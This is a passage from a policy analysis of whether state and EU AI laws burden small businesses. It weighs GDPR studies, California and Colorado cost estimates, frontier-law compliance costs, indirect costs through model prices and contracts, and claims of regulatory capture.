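The effect of a fixed cost near the $500 million revenue threshold does carry over to frontier laws. If a law cost $5 million a year, a developer might hold its revenue at $499 million for a while instead of growing by $20 million. But a company that doubles its revenue every year gets from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks, and it would hardly slow down to avoid that cost. It also couldn't avoid the cost by splitting in two, because the laws count affiliates' revenue together.

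Employee thresholds in other AI laws, such as the 50-employee threshold in Colorado's 2024 act, are much more like the French case. A firm with 49 employees that used AI in hiring would have had a reason to hesitate before hiring a 50th. Whether many firms would have held back depends on the cost of the required risk assessment, and a one-off document deters hiring less than a 2.3% tax on every worker.

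### The evidence from the GDPR

The closest precedent for a state AI law with broad coverage is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU passed it in April 2016 and began to enforce it on May 25, 2018. It applies to companies of any size, anywhere in the world, that target people in the EU. They must have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and must let people see, correct and delete it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

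In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which companies supplied each site with advertising, hosting, audience measurement and similar services. One week after the EU began enforcing its privacy law, the GDPR, sites used 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration, the extent to which a few companies dominate, rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained the most.

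By the end of the year, both changes had disappeared from the market as a whole, but they persisted in advertising, the part of the industry that regulators watched most closely. Concentration there was still 6.3% higher than before the law. The later figures are less certain than the first week's, because websites had been adding suppliers for years and might have continued without the law. Enforcement was weak in 2018, and websites may have gone back to small suppliers when they saw that nobody was being fined.

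Small suppliers in the GDPR study lost business because of their customers' choices, which is a separate problem from the fixed cost in the formula. A website is legally responsible for the data it shares, so it has a reason to prefer a supplier that looks unlikely to get it into trouble. The frontier laws create no such liability for a business that buys AI services. It may have other reasons to prefer a large supplier, but the GDPR study doesn't show how strong they are.

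The most alarming estimate of the GDPR's effects comes from a study of mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. The paper calculates that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

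A developer builds an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of building it. Suppose an app costs $4,000 to build and should earn $5,000. If privacy compliance adds $1,500, the developer drops the idea, but the same $1,500 would barely affect the developer of an app that should earn $5 million. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which apps will succeed, so some of the abandoned ones would have become popular. One finding fits this explanation. Apps launched after the GDPR had more users on average, as we would expect if developers had stopped building the less promising ones.

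A response from the University of Oxford (2022) gives a simpler explanation for the missing apps, which is that Google removed them. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it carried out its first major purge in 2018. Almost 117,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March, nearly two months before enforcement of the GDPR began. Apple had always removed old apps regularly, and its store had no similar drop. It lost 8% of its apps before the GDPR took effect and about 10% over the following quarters. If the law had caused a third of all apps to disappear, Apple's store should have shrunk by much more.

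Janßen and colleagues had concluded that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the sudden drop. The comparison with Apple makes that conclusion hard to accept for the apps that left. The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to a purge of old ones, although the Oxford researchers note that Google also tightened its review of submissions and changed its search rankings around the same time.

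The paper also has evidence that doesn't depend on the store's totals. In October 2019 the economists surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Administrative burdens were a problem for 85% of the developers, and 36% said they didn't know enough about the regulation's details. The survey missed any developers who had already given up, and those who answered may have blamed the law for products that were failing anyway. Even so, it is direct evidence that compliance stopped some small projects, and it is more convincing than the claim that a third of all apps disappeared.

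The app study is most relevant to startups that an AI law covers directly. A fixed cost can keep a startup from releasing a product with a small expected profit, and the public never sees what it missed. The frontier laws largely avoid this because they impose no duties on a developer for building an app on another company's model. If a state required a separate risk assessment for every AI app, the problem would be much more like the one Janßen and colleagues describe.

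*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) found that the GDPR's average effect on profits across all the industries studied was too small to distinguish from chance. Profits fell by 2.1% at information and communications technology companies that were more exposed to European consumers. Their sales didn't change, which suggests that they paid more to comply but kept their customers. A widely quoted claim that the GDPR reduced profits by 8%, and hurt small technology firms almost twice as much, comes from the 2022 working paper of the same title and is out of date.

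The published study covers 276,638 companies with patents in 31 countries outside the EU. It compares companies in industries that sell a lot to European consumers with companies in industries that sell little, before and after 2018. Non-recurring expenses rose, while ordinary operating costs did not. The fall in profits began in 2017, when companies were preparing for the law, and was no longer detectable from 2019. This looks like a one-time cost for new software and procedures. An established company pays it only once, but every new company still has to pay it when it starts.

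The results by firm size depend on how Frey and Presidente measured size. By sales, small and large firms did equally badly. By number of employees, the loss was about two percentage points greater for small firms. By total assets, only small firms had a significant loss. Frey and Presidente conclude that the main burden fell on smaller companies, but they urge caution because their database contains too many large, old and productive firms. "Small" in this study means below the country's average, so a small firm could be far bigger than a restaurant or a ten-person startup. The study gives some support to premise 1, but it can't show what happened to the smallest businesses.

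In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues compared how much data European and American companies stored and processed before and after the GDPR. European firms reduced their storage by 26% and their processing by 15% relative to similar American firms. The researchers estimate that the law acted like a 22% increase in the price of data. However, data is a small share of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%.

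A large percentage increase in one input can be a small increase in the cost of running a business. For example, if a firm spends 0.2% of its revenue on compliance and an AI law raises that spending by half, the firm then spends 0.3%.

According to survey figures in ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies*, which Demirer and colleagues cite, GDPR compliance typically cost from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms to $70 million for large ones. Large firms paid 41 times as much, so much of the cost grew with size. But a large company can easily have several hundred times the revenue of a medium-sized one, in which case the smaller company still paid a larger share of its revenue. The lower figure can't describe a typical small business, since a firm with $2 million in revenue couldn't spend $1.7 million on privacy compliance and survive.

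Demirer told MIT Sloan that if privacy rules hit small firms harder, policymakers "may want to provide exemptions, if they can, based on firm size." California, New York and Illinois included such exemptions for most of their frontier duties. Connecticut's hiring rules have no size exemption, which makes them the closest counterpart to the GDPR among the four states' AI laws. But they require much less than the GDPR. Connecticut requires a written notice, while a small company that sells to Europeans may also need new systems for handling consent and deleting customers' data.

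## Estimates of what AI laws cost small businesses

The third premise of the small-business argument is that compliance costs enough to change what small firms do. Advocates support this premise with dollar figures, job forecasts and surveys. Most of these concern laws on personal data or the use of AI. The only published estimate for a frontier law is based on answers from chatbots.

### The $16,000 figure from California

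Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, warned that California's privacy regulator would "saddle small businesses in California with nearly $16,000 in annual compliance costs." The number comes from the regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, which estimated that a package of new rules would cost a small business $15,831 a year, on top of an initial cost of $6,058 to $36,950. The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, which state officials signed in August and September 2025, gives a slightly higher annual figure of $16,377.

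The package's rules on automated decisions account for only 9% of its cost over ten years. Annual cybersecurity audits account for 71%, and the rest comes from privacy risk assessments and updates to older rules. Crenshaw and Richards acknowledge that their figure includes privacy and cybersecurity requirements, but they use it to argue against state AI laws. The package is not a frontier law, and a company that sold personal data and had never used AI could still have to pay for the cybersecurity audit.

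Few small businesses have to follow these rules. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the original study for the agency, defines a small business as one with fewer than 100 employees and less than $15 million in revenue. The rules cover a business of that size only if it gets more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information, or if it buys, sells or shares the information of more than 100,000 people a year. The agency estimates that between 6,915 and 27,659 of the state's millions of small businesses meet one of these conditions.

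Crenshaw and Richards give the example of a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI to expand into other states. The rules would apply to a coffee shop only if it traded in the data of 100,000 people. An eight-person company that sells marketing lists would be a more realistic example. The same conditions apply to the 29.2 million small businesses outside California that, according to the article, would have to bear significant costs to operate in every market.

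Even a covered business would often pay less than $15,831. The agency's ten-year total of $4.83 billion averages about $9,200 a year for each of the 52,326 covered businesses of all sizes. The $15,831 figure probably applies to a small firm that must meet most of the requirements, including the audit.

The cost of the automated-decision rules alone is more useful for the debate over AI. The agency expects them to cost 5,233 businesses $448 million over ten years, or about $8,600 a year each. That average includes large companies, but $8,600 would be a real expense for a small one. A firm with $2 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of it on compliance.

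The agency's figures also depend heavily on judgment. Behnke and colleagues estimated the first-year cost of an earlier draft at $3.5 billion. According to a critique published by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024), this was too low because it counted only wages and contractor payments, not how businesses and consumers would respond to the rules. The agency then narrowed the draft, for example by limiting the automated-decision rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Its ten-year estimate fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion.

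Some of that drop came from a change in how the agency estimated costs. It decided that existing law should already have every business using a cybersecurity framework, so it cut the estimated audit hours by 30% for all of them, though a small firm without a framework saves nothing from this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025) objected that the automated-decision rules would cost much more than the $143 million the agency then expected, because the definition would still cover many AI systems.

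The agency's estimate of the benefits is even harder to trust. It raised its ten-year estimate from $186 billion to $282 billion, nearly all from less cybercrime, even though it had made the rules less demanding and delayed some of the audits.

### The forecast of 40,000 lost jobs in Colorado

*Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) forecasts that Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, would leave the state with roughly 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less economic output in 2030. The report was written for the Common Sense Institute, a research group whose stated mission is to promote and protect Colorado's economy. The act regulated the use of AI in important decisions about people, so it wasn't a frontier law either.

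The forecast comes from REMI, a commercial model of the regional economy. A user enters a change, such as higher costs in one industry, and the model calculates the effects on prices, investment and jobs elsewhere. Young and colleagues entered a 1% increase in production costs in finance, real estate, healthcare, education, insurance and legal services. The model predicted losses of about 13,300 jobs from the cost increase in healthcare, 11,000 from real estate, 10,000 from finance and 5,000 from the other three sectors.

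They chose the 1% partly because data were scarce and partly "to demonstrate that even a minimal cost burden" could do significant damage, rather than deriving it from what the act required. They also call it highly conservative, which is hard to accept. Demirer and colleagues estimated that the GDPR, a much broader law, raised firms' production costs by between 0.1% and 0.6%. The 1% increase also applies to everything a hospital spends, including nurses' wages and heating, although the act concerned only certain decisions made with AI. It also applies to firms with fewer than 50 employees, which the act exempted from assessing risks.

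The assumed cost increase of 1% largely determines the result, because the model's output is roughly proportional to its input. If the report had assumed 0.1%, the same method would have predicted about 4,000 lost jobs. Results for 2030 vary widely across the report's several other runs of the model.

| Assumed effect of the act | Jobs lost | GDP lost |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in venture capital investment falls by 17% | 328 | $61 million |
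| Growth in venture capital investment falls by 39.6% | 764 | $143 million |
| Spending on HR technology rises by 10% | 1,480 | $171 million |
| The technology sector's contribution to growth falls by about 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Production costs rise by 1% in six sectors | About 40,000 | Over $4 billion |

The two venture capital runs use a study of the GDPR by Jia, Jin and Wagman, which found that European technology companies attracted less investment after the law. Young and colleagues assumed that Colorado's economy would grow by $28 billion in 2026 and that each $1 million of GDP brings $10,426 in venture capital. That gives $292 million in new investment, which a 17% reduction would cut by about $50 million. The GDPR is an imperfect guide to a state AI act, but the 17% is a measurement from a similar case.

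The run that produced 30,359 lost jobs has much weaker support. The European study found that the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. Young and colleagues applied roughly the same percentage to the whole technology sector's contribution to Colorado's growth, which made the predicted job losses 40 times as large. The European finding doesn't imply that a technology sector grows 40% more slowly when its startups raise 40% less per deal, since most of the sector's output comes from established companies. In June 2026, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) published an opinion piece that cited potential losses of 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion from the act but left out the smaller estimates.

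The HR estimate is the most relevant to an ordinary small employer. It uses figures from the research firm Gartner, which found that companies spend an average of $2,810 per employee on HR, 8.4% of it on technology. A 10% increase in that technology spending is about $24 per employee, or $470 a year for a company with 20 employees. The 10% is another guess. The method also scales the whole cost with the number of employees, but part of the cost is fixed, so $470 is probably too low for a small firm. Even so, the error would have to be very large for the actual cost to make the company give up its software.

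The Chamber then extended the Colorado forecast to the whole country. Crenshaw and Richards report that national rules like Colorado's could slow small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17% and lead to the loss of 92,000 jobs. They also give a much larger estimate, a loss of 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. That estimate uses a 1% fall in productivity, which they say the Common Sense Institute projects for Colorado.

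Young and colleagues took the 1% fall from an estimate for Florida by the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, and used it as a scenario for Colorado, not a projection. They say the Florida estimate rests solely on an assumption, and that the 1% means productivity growth that never happens rather than an actual decline. An argument for national policy later presented their scenario as a projection.

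The estimates are also hard to reconcile. The James Madison Institute calculated a loss of $38 billion for Florida alone, about 70% of the Chamber's figure for the entire country. The two figures may cover different periods, but a gap that large suggests that modeling choices affect the estimates more than any law's requirements do.

### How Colorado replaced its AI act

The Future of Privacy Forum noted that SB 24-205 closely followed Connecticut's SB 2, which did not pass. A business using AI for important decisions would have had to run a risk management program, assess the system every year, notify the people affected, explain unfavorable decisions and let people appeal to a human. Developers would have had to document their systems' training data, limits and testing. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 but said he was "concerned about the impact this law may have" on the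 technology industry, according to MultiState.

The act was to take effect on February 1, 2026. A bill to soften it, SB 318, failed in the 2025 session. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that in late August 2025 legislators postponed the start to June 30, 2026, because of concerns that the act was too burdensome for AI developers. *Unintended Costs* also came out that August. Consumer Reports, the state's AFL-CIO and other supporters of the act argued that workers and consumers often have no recourse when a hidden algorithm rejects them because of wrong or biased information. The institute's forecasts generally leave out such effects on consumers, so they could not be used to judge whether the act was worth its cost.

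Elon Musk's company xAI then sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the act. On April 27, 2026, a federal court granted their joint request to suspend enforcement (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, *AI Regulatory Roundup*, 2026). Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, with less than two weeks left in the session. The bill became law that month and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

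The replacement removed the requirements that would have taken the most specialist work. The bill as introduced dropped the risk management programs, the extensive risk assessments and the duty to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. A business that uses automated technology to materially influence an important decision must instead:

- tell people about the technology when they encounter it
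- describe the technology's role in plain language within 30 days of an unfavorable outcome
- let people correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review

Suppose a property manager with ten employees uses software to screen tenants and rejects 40 applicants a year. Under the new rules, the company writes one notice and sends 40 short descriptions, most of which it can probably base on a template. The developer has to document the software's intended uses and known limitations for the company, which should help it write the descriptions. Human review is harder to budget for because the cost depends on how many applicants request it. If the company makes a mistake, it has 60 days to fix it before the attorney general can act, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The bill gave applicants no new right to sue.

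The old act already exempted this company from the risk assessments. A company with 80 employees was not exempt, so it saves more from the change. The smallest firms benefit mainly from no longer having an open-ended duty of reasonable care, which could have meant paying a lawyer to find out what it required.

The court's order also covers any replacement passed in the 2026 session. It bars the attorney general from even opening an investigation until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI doesn't have to file that request until 28 days after the state finishes writing its rules. The new act may therefore take effect in January before the attorney general can enforce it against any business.

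Cost arguments clearly influenced this outcome. The governor worried about the burden on industry from the day he signed the act, legislators delayed it for the same reason, and the replacement cut the most expensive requirements. However, the replacement came only days after the court suspended enforcement, so the lawsuit probably explains much of the timing. With SB 24-205 repealed, nobody will find out what full compliance would have cost, or whether the forecast of 40,000 lost jobs was roughly correct.

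The Colorado Chamber of Commerce argues in an opinion piece that the act did harm before it took effect, citing a 2026 report by its own foundation that linked the act's passage to an exodus of technology companies. This is possible because a company choosing where to open an office will consider laws about to take effect. But companies also leave because of taxes, rents and the supply of workers. To separate the act's effect from these, researchers would have to compare Colorado with similar states that passed no such law.

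### What small firms say they would do

Surveys give more direct evidence about small firms' behavior. Crenshaw and Richards report that 65% of small businesses worry about rising legal and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. A third of owners said they would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with regulations like Colorado's and California's, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all.

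These answers would support premise 3 if owners acted on them, but they are predictions about a hypothetical. They also depend on what owners think the laws require. An owner who has heard that California's rules cost a small business $16,000 a year could sensibly say she would use less AI, even though the rules almost certainly don't cover her. The survey of German app developers by Janßen and colleagues is stronger evidence because it covered products the developers had already withdrawn or abandoned.

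Crenshaw and Richards also say that 82% of small businesses using AI added workers in the previous year, and suggest that regulation would threaten this growth. The figure doesn't show that AI caused the hiring, since a business that is already growing has more money to spend on software and staff.

By June 2026, U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveys showed that small businesses were widely using generative AI, according to TechInformed's *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption*. The Chamber's Marty Durbin told a House subcommittee that month that fragmented rules could raise these firms' compliance and litigation costs. State laws had not prevented adoption, though they may have slowed it.

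Morgan Stevens, privacy fellowship manager at the App Association, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, warned of "mountains of fees for potential missteps" if every state copied Colorado. She also wrote that the full economic impact "remains uncertain." The fees she meant are the act's fines, which a firm that follows the law doesn't pay, though it may spend money on lawyers to make sure it complies.

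### The European estimates

The European Union had a similar dispute in 2021 over its proposed AI Act. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, calculated that the act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and that a small or medium-sized firm would pay up to €400,000 to use one high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include tools for hiring and lending. The center took its inputs from a study for the European Commission by a team that included researchers from CEPS, a Brussels think tank.

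The CEPS researchers objected to this use of their numbers. They had expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk, and their highest cost estimate was for a company that wasn't already doing anything the act required. Most of the €400,000 was the cost of setting up a quality management system, which many manufacturers and medical companies already have. A startup without one would still face a large bill, so the figure may be reasonable as a worst case, but it isn't typical for a small firm. The 2021 proposal also had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so these estimates are of little use for predicting the cost of a frontier law.

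### What the frontier laws cost the companies they bind

No legislature, agency or developer appears to have published an estimate of what SB 53, the amended RAISE Act or SB 315 costs frontier developers. Legislative fiscal analyses cover effects on the state's budget. In an analysis of SB 53, for example, the California Legislature expected the bill to cost the state's Department of Justice in the low millions of dollars a year.

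The closest thing to an estimate is for the RAISE Act before its 2026 amendments. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* asked leading language models to read the act and estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply with it. Their answers for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the work would take the equivalent of roughly 0.5 to 1.4 full-time employees.

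AEI had tried the method before in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, which called official estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable." It had ChatGPT, Claude and Grok play compliance officers at companies subject to new rules, including California's privacy package. The models often gave first-year figures similar to the official ones, but higher ongoing costs. The similarity may not mean much, because the official estimates could have been in the models' training data.

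The method produces much wider ranges for broader bills. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* applied it to AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, and estimated costs of $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade. The total for the economy ranged from billions to the low trillions of dollars, which is too wide to be of much use to a legislator. AEI acknowledges that the range suggests substantial uncertainty and that the total probably includes too many companies. The RAISE estimate is more plausible because the act requires a short list of documents, but the estimate counts only hours of work, and following a safety framework also takes computing power and outside testers.

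At $200 an hour, a rate assumed for illustration, AEI's range comes to between $214,000 and $562,000. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest company that has to meet every requirement, that cost is roughly 0.04% to 0.11% of revenue.

A higher estimate adds the requirements of all three states. If the developer hires ten specialists at $400,000 each and pays $2 million for the Illinois audit, $2 million for outside lawyers and $1 million in fees to each of the two states that charge them, the total is $10 million a year, or 2% of revenue. That would matter to a company near the threshold, especially one that was losing money, but it is less than a tenth of the $110 million in chip rental for a single training run of 10^26 operations. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, $10 million is 0.05% of revenue.

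Much of this spending wouldn't be new for developers that already had safety frameworks. Companies that only use or build on someone else's model have no direct cost. Under New York's amended law, this holds even if they host the model themselves, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

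## How costs could reach firms that the frontier laws exempt

A business with no duties under the frontier laws may still buy from, sell to or raise money from companies that the laws affect. A developer could charge more, change its contracts or stop publishing models that small firms build on. Customers and investors could ask a startup for safety documents that no statute requires it to have.

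### Higher prices for models

Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spends $20 million a year on compliance and raises all its prices enough to recover the money. The increase is

$20 million / $10 billion = 0.2%.

A small firm that spends $50,000 a year on the developer's models would pay another $100, and a startup that spends $1 million would pay another $2,000. A staffing agency that rents screening software for $10,000 a year would pay about $4 more if a fifth of that price covers the vendor's model bill. Compliance would have to cost the developer $1 billion a year to add $5,000 to the small firm's $50,000 bill.

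A developer with only $500 million in revenue would have to raise prices by 4% to recover the same $20 million, but its customers could switch to a larger rival. Even the $100 is probably too high, because it assumes that customers pay the whole cost. Compliance is mostly a fixed cost, so it doesn't change what the developer spends to serve one more request. A developer that already charges the most profitable price therefore has little reason to raise it.

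Model prices changed by far more than 0.2% in 2026. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) predicted that scarce computing power would push them up, and *Ballooning AI costs have Canadian startups weighing alternatives* (Riehl, 2026) reported founders preparing for increases in June. Prices then fell. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), OpenAI introduced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and cut both prices by 80% on July 30. A firm with a $50,000 Luna bill at the old prices would have paid $10,000 for the same use, saving 400 times the illustrative compliance cost. An index of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic per token fell 48% between late February and October, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips,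 2026).

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the price cut to more efficient operation. Woolf also points to competition, since at its old price Luna would have compared badly with a model from DeepSeek. California's law was in force throughout. Prices might have fallen slightly further without it, but nobody could detect an effect of 0.2% among changes this large.

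### Contract terms

A developer could pass on some of the compliance work rather than the cost. It might need customers to tell it about a critical safety incident so that it can report the incident on time, so its contracts could require them to notify it within a day. A small firm usually has to accept such terms as written.

The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) used part of its alert on SB 53 to tell businesses that use AI for underwriting, credit decisions or fraud prevention to pay attention to the act, although it described the act as aimed primarily at large developers. Nobody appears to have compared the terms developers set for customers before and after the laws took effect, so it is unclear whether any customer has taken on new duties.

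A notification clause would rarely matter, because the laws define critical safety incidents narrowly. Most of the cost would come from reviewing the contract. Many small firms would accept the new terms without legal review, but a firm that paid a lawyer $400 an hour for two hours of review would spend $800, eight times the illustrative price increase of $100.

### Fewer or later open-weight models

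An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. A startup that has downloaded one can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices or withdraws the model. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and many startups, argues that these models let small companies build on advanced AI without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task.

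Frontier laws could reduce the supply of open-weight models if publishing a model's weights made compliance harder. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) warned that the RAISE Act would make developers responsible for uses they couldn't oversee, and would force many open projects to close or leave New York. The trade group was describing the 2025 text, which has since been replaced. That text required safeguards against unreasonable risk, including risk from other people's use of a model.

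In *More on SB 53*, Neil Chilson, a critic of California's bill, identified a narrower problem. A developer has to publish a transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the bill didn't specify whose modifications count. A developer can't report on changes made by an anonymous stranger. Chilson thought adding one sentence to the bill would fix this. The duty arises when a developer releases a model, so a court would probably not extend it to versions modified by strangers, but a cautious legal department might still prefer to keep the weights private.

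Small firms have better open models to choose from than they did when California's law took effect. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models in July 2026 at a fraction of the cost. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimates that the gap between open and closed models, or between Chinese and American ones, had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months.

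That is weak evidence about American developers, however. OpenAI's Lehane (2025) told Governor Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws. An American company might have held back a model because of SB 53 without anyone outside knowing, but it might equally have done so to protect its sales.

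The open letter was a response to possible federal restrictions, not to state frontier laws. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune that a ban on Chinese models would set an awful precedent (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). A ban would also take away models that small firms already use, which no state disclosure rule does.

Delays in getting new models could be much more expensive for small firms than higher prices. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year, though benchmarks may exaggerate the decline. At that rate, a firm that always got new models a month late would pay 14% to 21% more for the same capability, or roughly $7,000 to $10,600 more on a $50,000 bill.

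The current laws need not cause such a delay, because a developer can publish its transparency report on the day of release without waiting for approval. The assessments in California's proposed AB 1 could cause one. The bill's suspension orders could also discourage developers from publishing model weights, because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

### Paperwork from customers, and its benefits

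Large customers may demand safety documents from every supplier, including those the law exempts. Onit's *Summary of SB 53*, a guide from a legal software company, advises procurement teams to request and evaluate vendors' system cards and safety frameworks. A hospital might send the same questionnaire to every vendor, including a startup with twelve employees. If each questionnaire takes ten hours to answer at $100 an hour, a startup with 20 such customers would spend $20,000. Insurers could ask similar questions before selling the startup a policy.

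Under these illustrative figures, paperwork is the largest indirect cost for a startup that sells to large organizations, apart from a persistent delay in getting new models. There is little public evidence of how often buyers ask for this paperwork, and Onit's advice shows only what one vendor recommends. Large buyers already commonly ask suppliers about privacy and security, and a startup can answer many questions about a model by forwarding the developer's published documents.

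Those documents are also the main benefit that frontier laws offer small firms. A startup can't afford to test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and it can't inspect how the developer protects the model's weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that public assessments of the frameworks can help companies that build on frontier models understand the operational and legal risks they might inherit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists customers and downstream developers among those who would want to know whether a company follows its framework, which outsiders often can't tell. From 2028, the audit summaries that Illinois requires should give them some of this information for free.

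The information that the frontier laws require developers to publish is useful mainly to startups whose own customers worry about severe risks. An accountant choosing a chatbot wants to know how often it gets tax rules wrong, and the frontier laws don't require developers to publish that. California's annual incident summaries, which start in 2027, won't help her compare suppliers either, because the state will anonymize them.

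### Investors and the revenue threshold

An investor may hesitate to fund a startup that will take on new duties if it succeeds. Chilson argues that revenue thresholds can reduce the number of startups that grow to compete with larger companies. He also advises exempt firms to plan for the exemption to narrow or disappear, since the Legislature found that smaller companies' models may need further legislation.

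This concern is remote for most startups because they will never train a frontier model. Investors in the few that do usually hope for revenue far above $500 million, so the cost of crossing the threshold should rarely decide whether they invest. A startup that expected to stay near $500 million would be less attractive to them.

Investors could also expect a startup to follow the rules before it has to. The National Law Review has told startups that voluntarily aligning with SB 53 can signal "institutional readiness". If investors demanded this, the exemption would save a startup less money than it appears to.

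Investors were still funding AI startups in 2026. In August, Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that the coding startup Lovable had raised $400 million at a $13.3 billion valuation. But Lovable is best known for a product built on other companies' models, so its success doesn't show how investors treat startups that train their own. So few startups train frontier models that any effect of the laws on their funding would be hard to measure.

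### Whether large developers use regulation to keep rivals out

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's view that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

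The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. The name comes from laws against Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they profited. Under this theory, sincere AI safety advocates would provide the moral case for rules that happen to favor large developers.

The theory holds only if the rules burden rivals more than incumbents, as a fixed cost does when small firms must pay it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that heavy compliance costs can entrench large laboratories because only they can afford to comply, and it recommends duties proportional to a model's capability.

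But the current laws spare small rivals most of that cost. Anthropic's chief executive made this point to his critics in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that the company had proposed an early version of SB 53's revenue exemption, and that harming startups made no sense when tens of thousands of them were its customers. Even Chilson, who thinks the law's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size, accepts that the exemption arguably keeps the law from protecting incumbents against smaller competitors. The companies at a disadvantage are those with revenue slightly above $500 million.

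Most large developers fought state regulation in 2025. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, and Lehane asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He also asked the state to exempt small developers. OpenAI wrote in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* found that every US frontier developer opposed strong regulation to some degree, and that all except Anthropic supported federal preemption of state laws. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into new political groups promoting AI.

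CCIA, which represents large technology companies, came closest to asking for rules that would burden small rivals. It complained that the California and New York bills focused on large developers and overlooked risky models from smaller ones. Covering smaller developers would have given incumbents the protection that Sacks described, but legislators kept the exemptions. CCIA opposed both bills, so it probably made the complaint more to argue against them than to create a barrier to entry.

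The lobbying was more mixed in 2026. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a request that one software executive said could create a barrier to competition (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A week later, the company sent a letter supporting a California bill on companion chatbots for children (OpenAI, *Senate Bill 1119*, 2026). In June, Anthropic proposed letting the federal government block frontier models that fail independent safety checks (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

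Anthropic was also the only frontier laboratory that didn't sign the open-weights letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Sacks suggested that it was using safety concerns to shield its closed models from competition, Quartz (2026) reported. Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that was never his goal. OpenAI and Google would have gained the same protection, but they signed the letter. Some other signatories had a commercial interest in open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out computing power.

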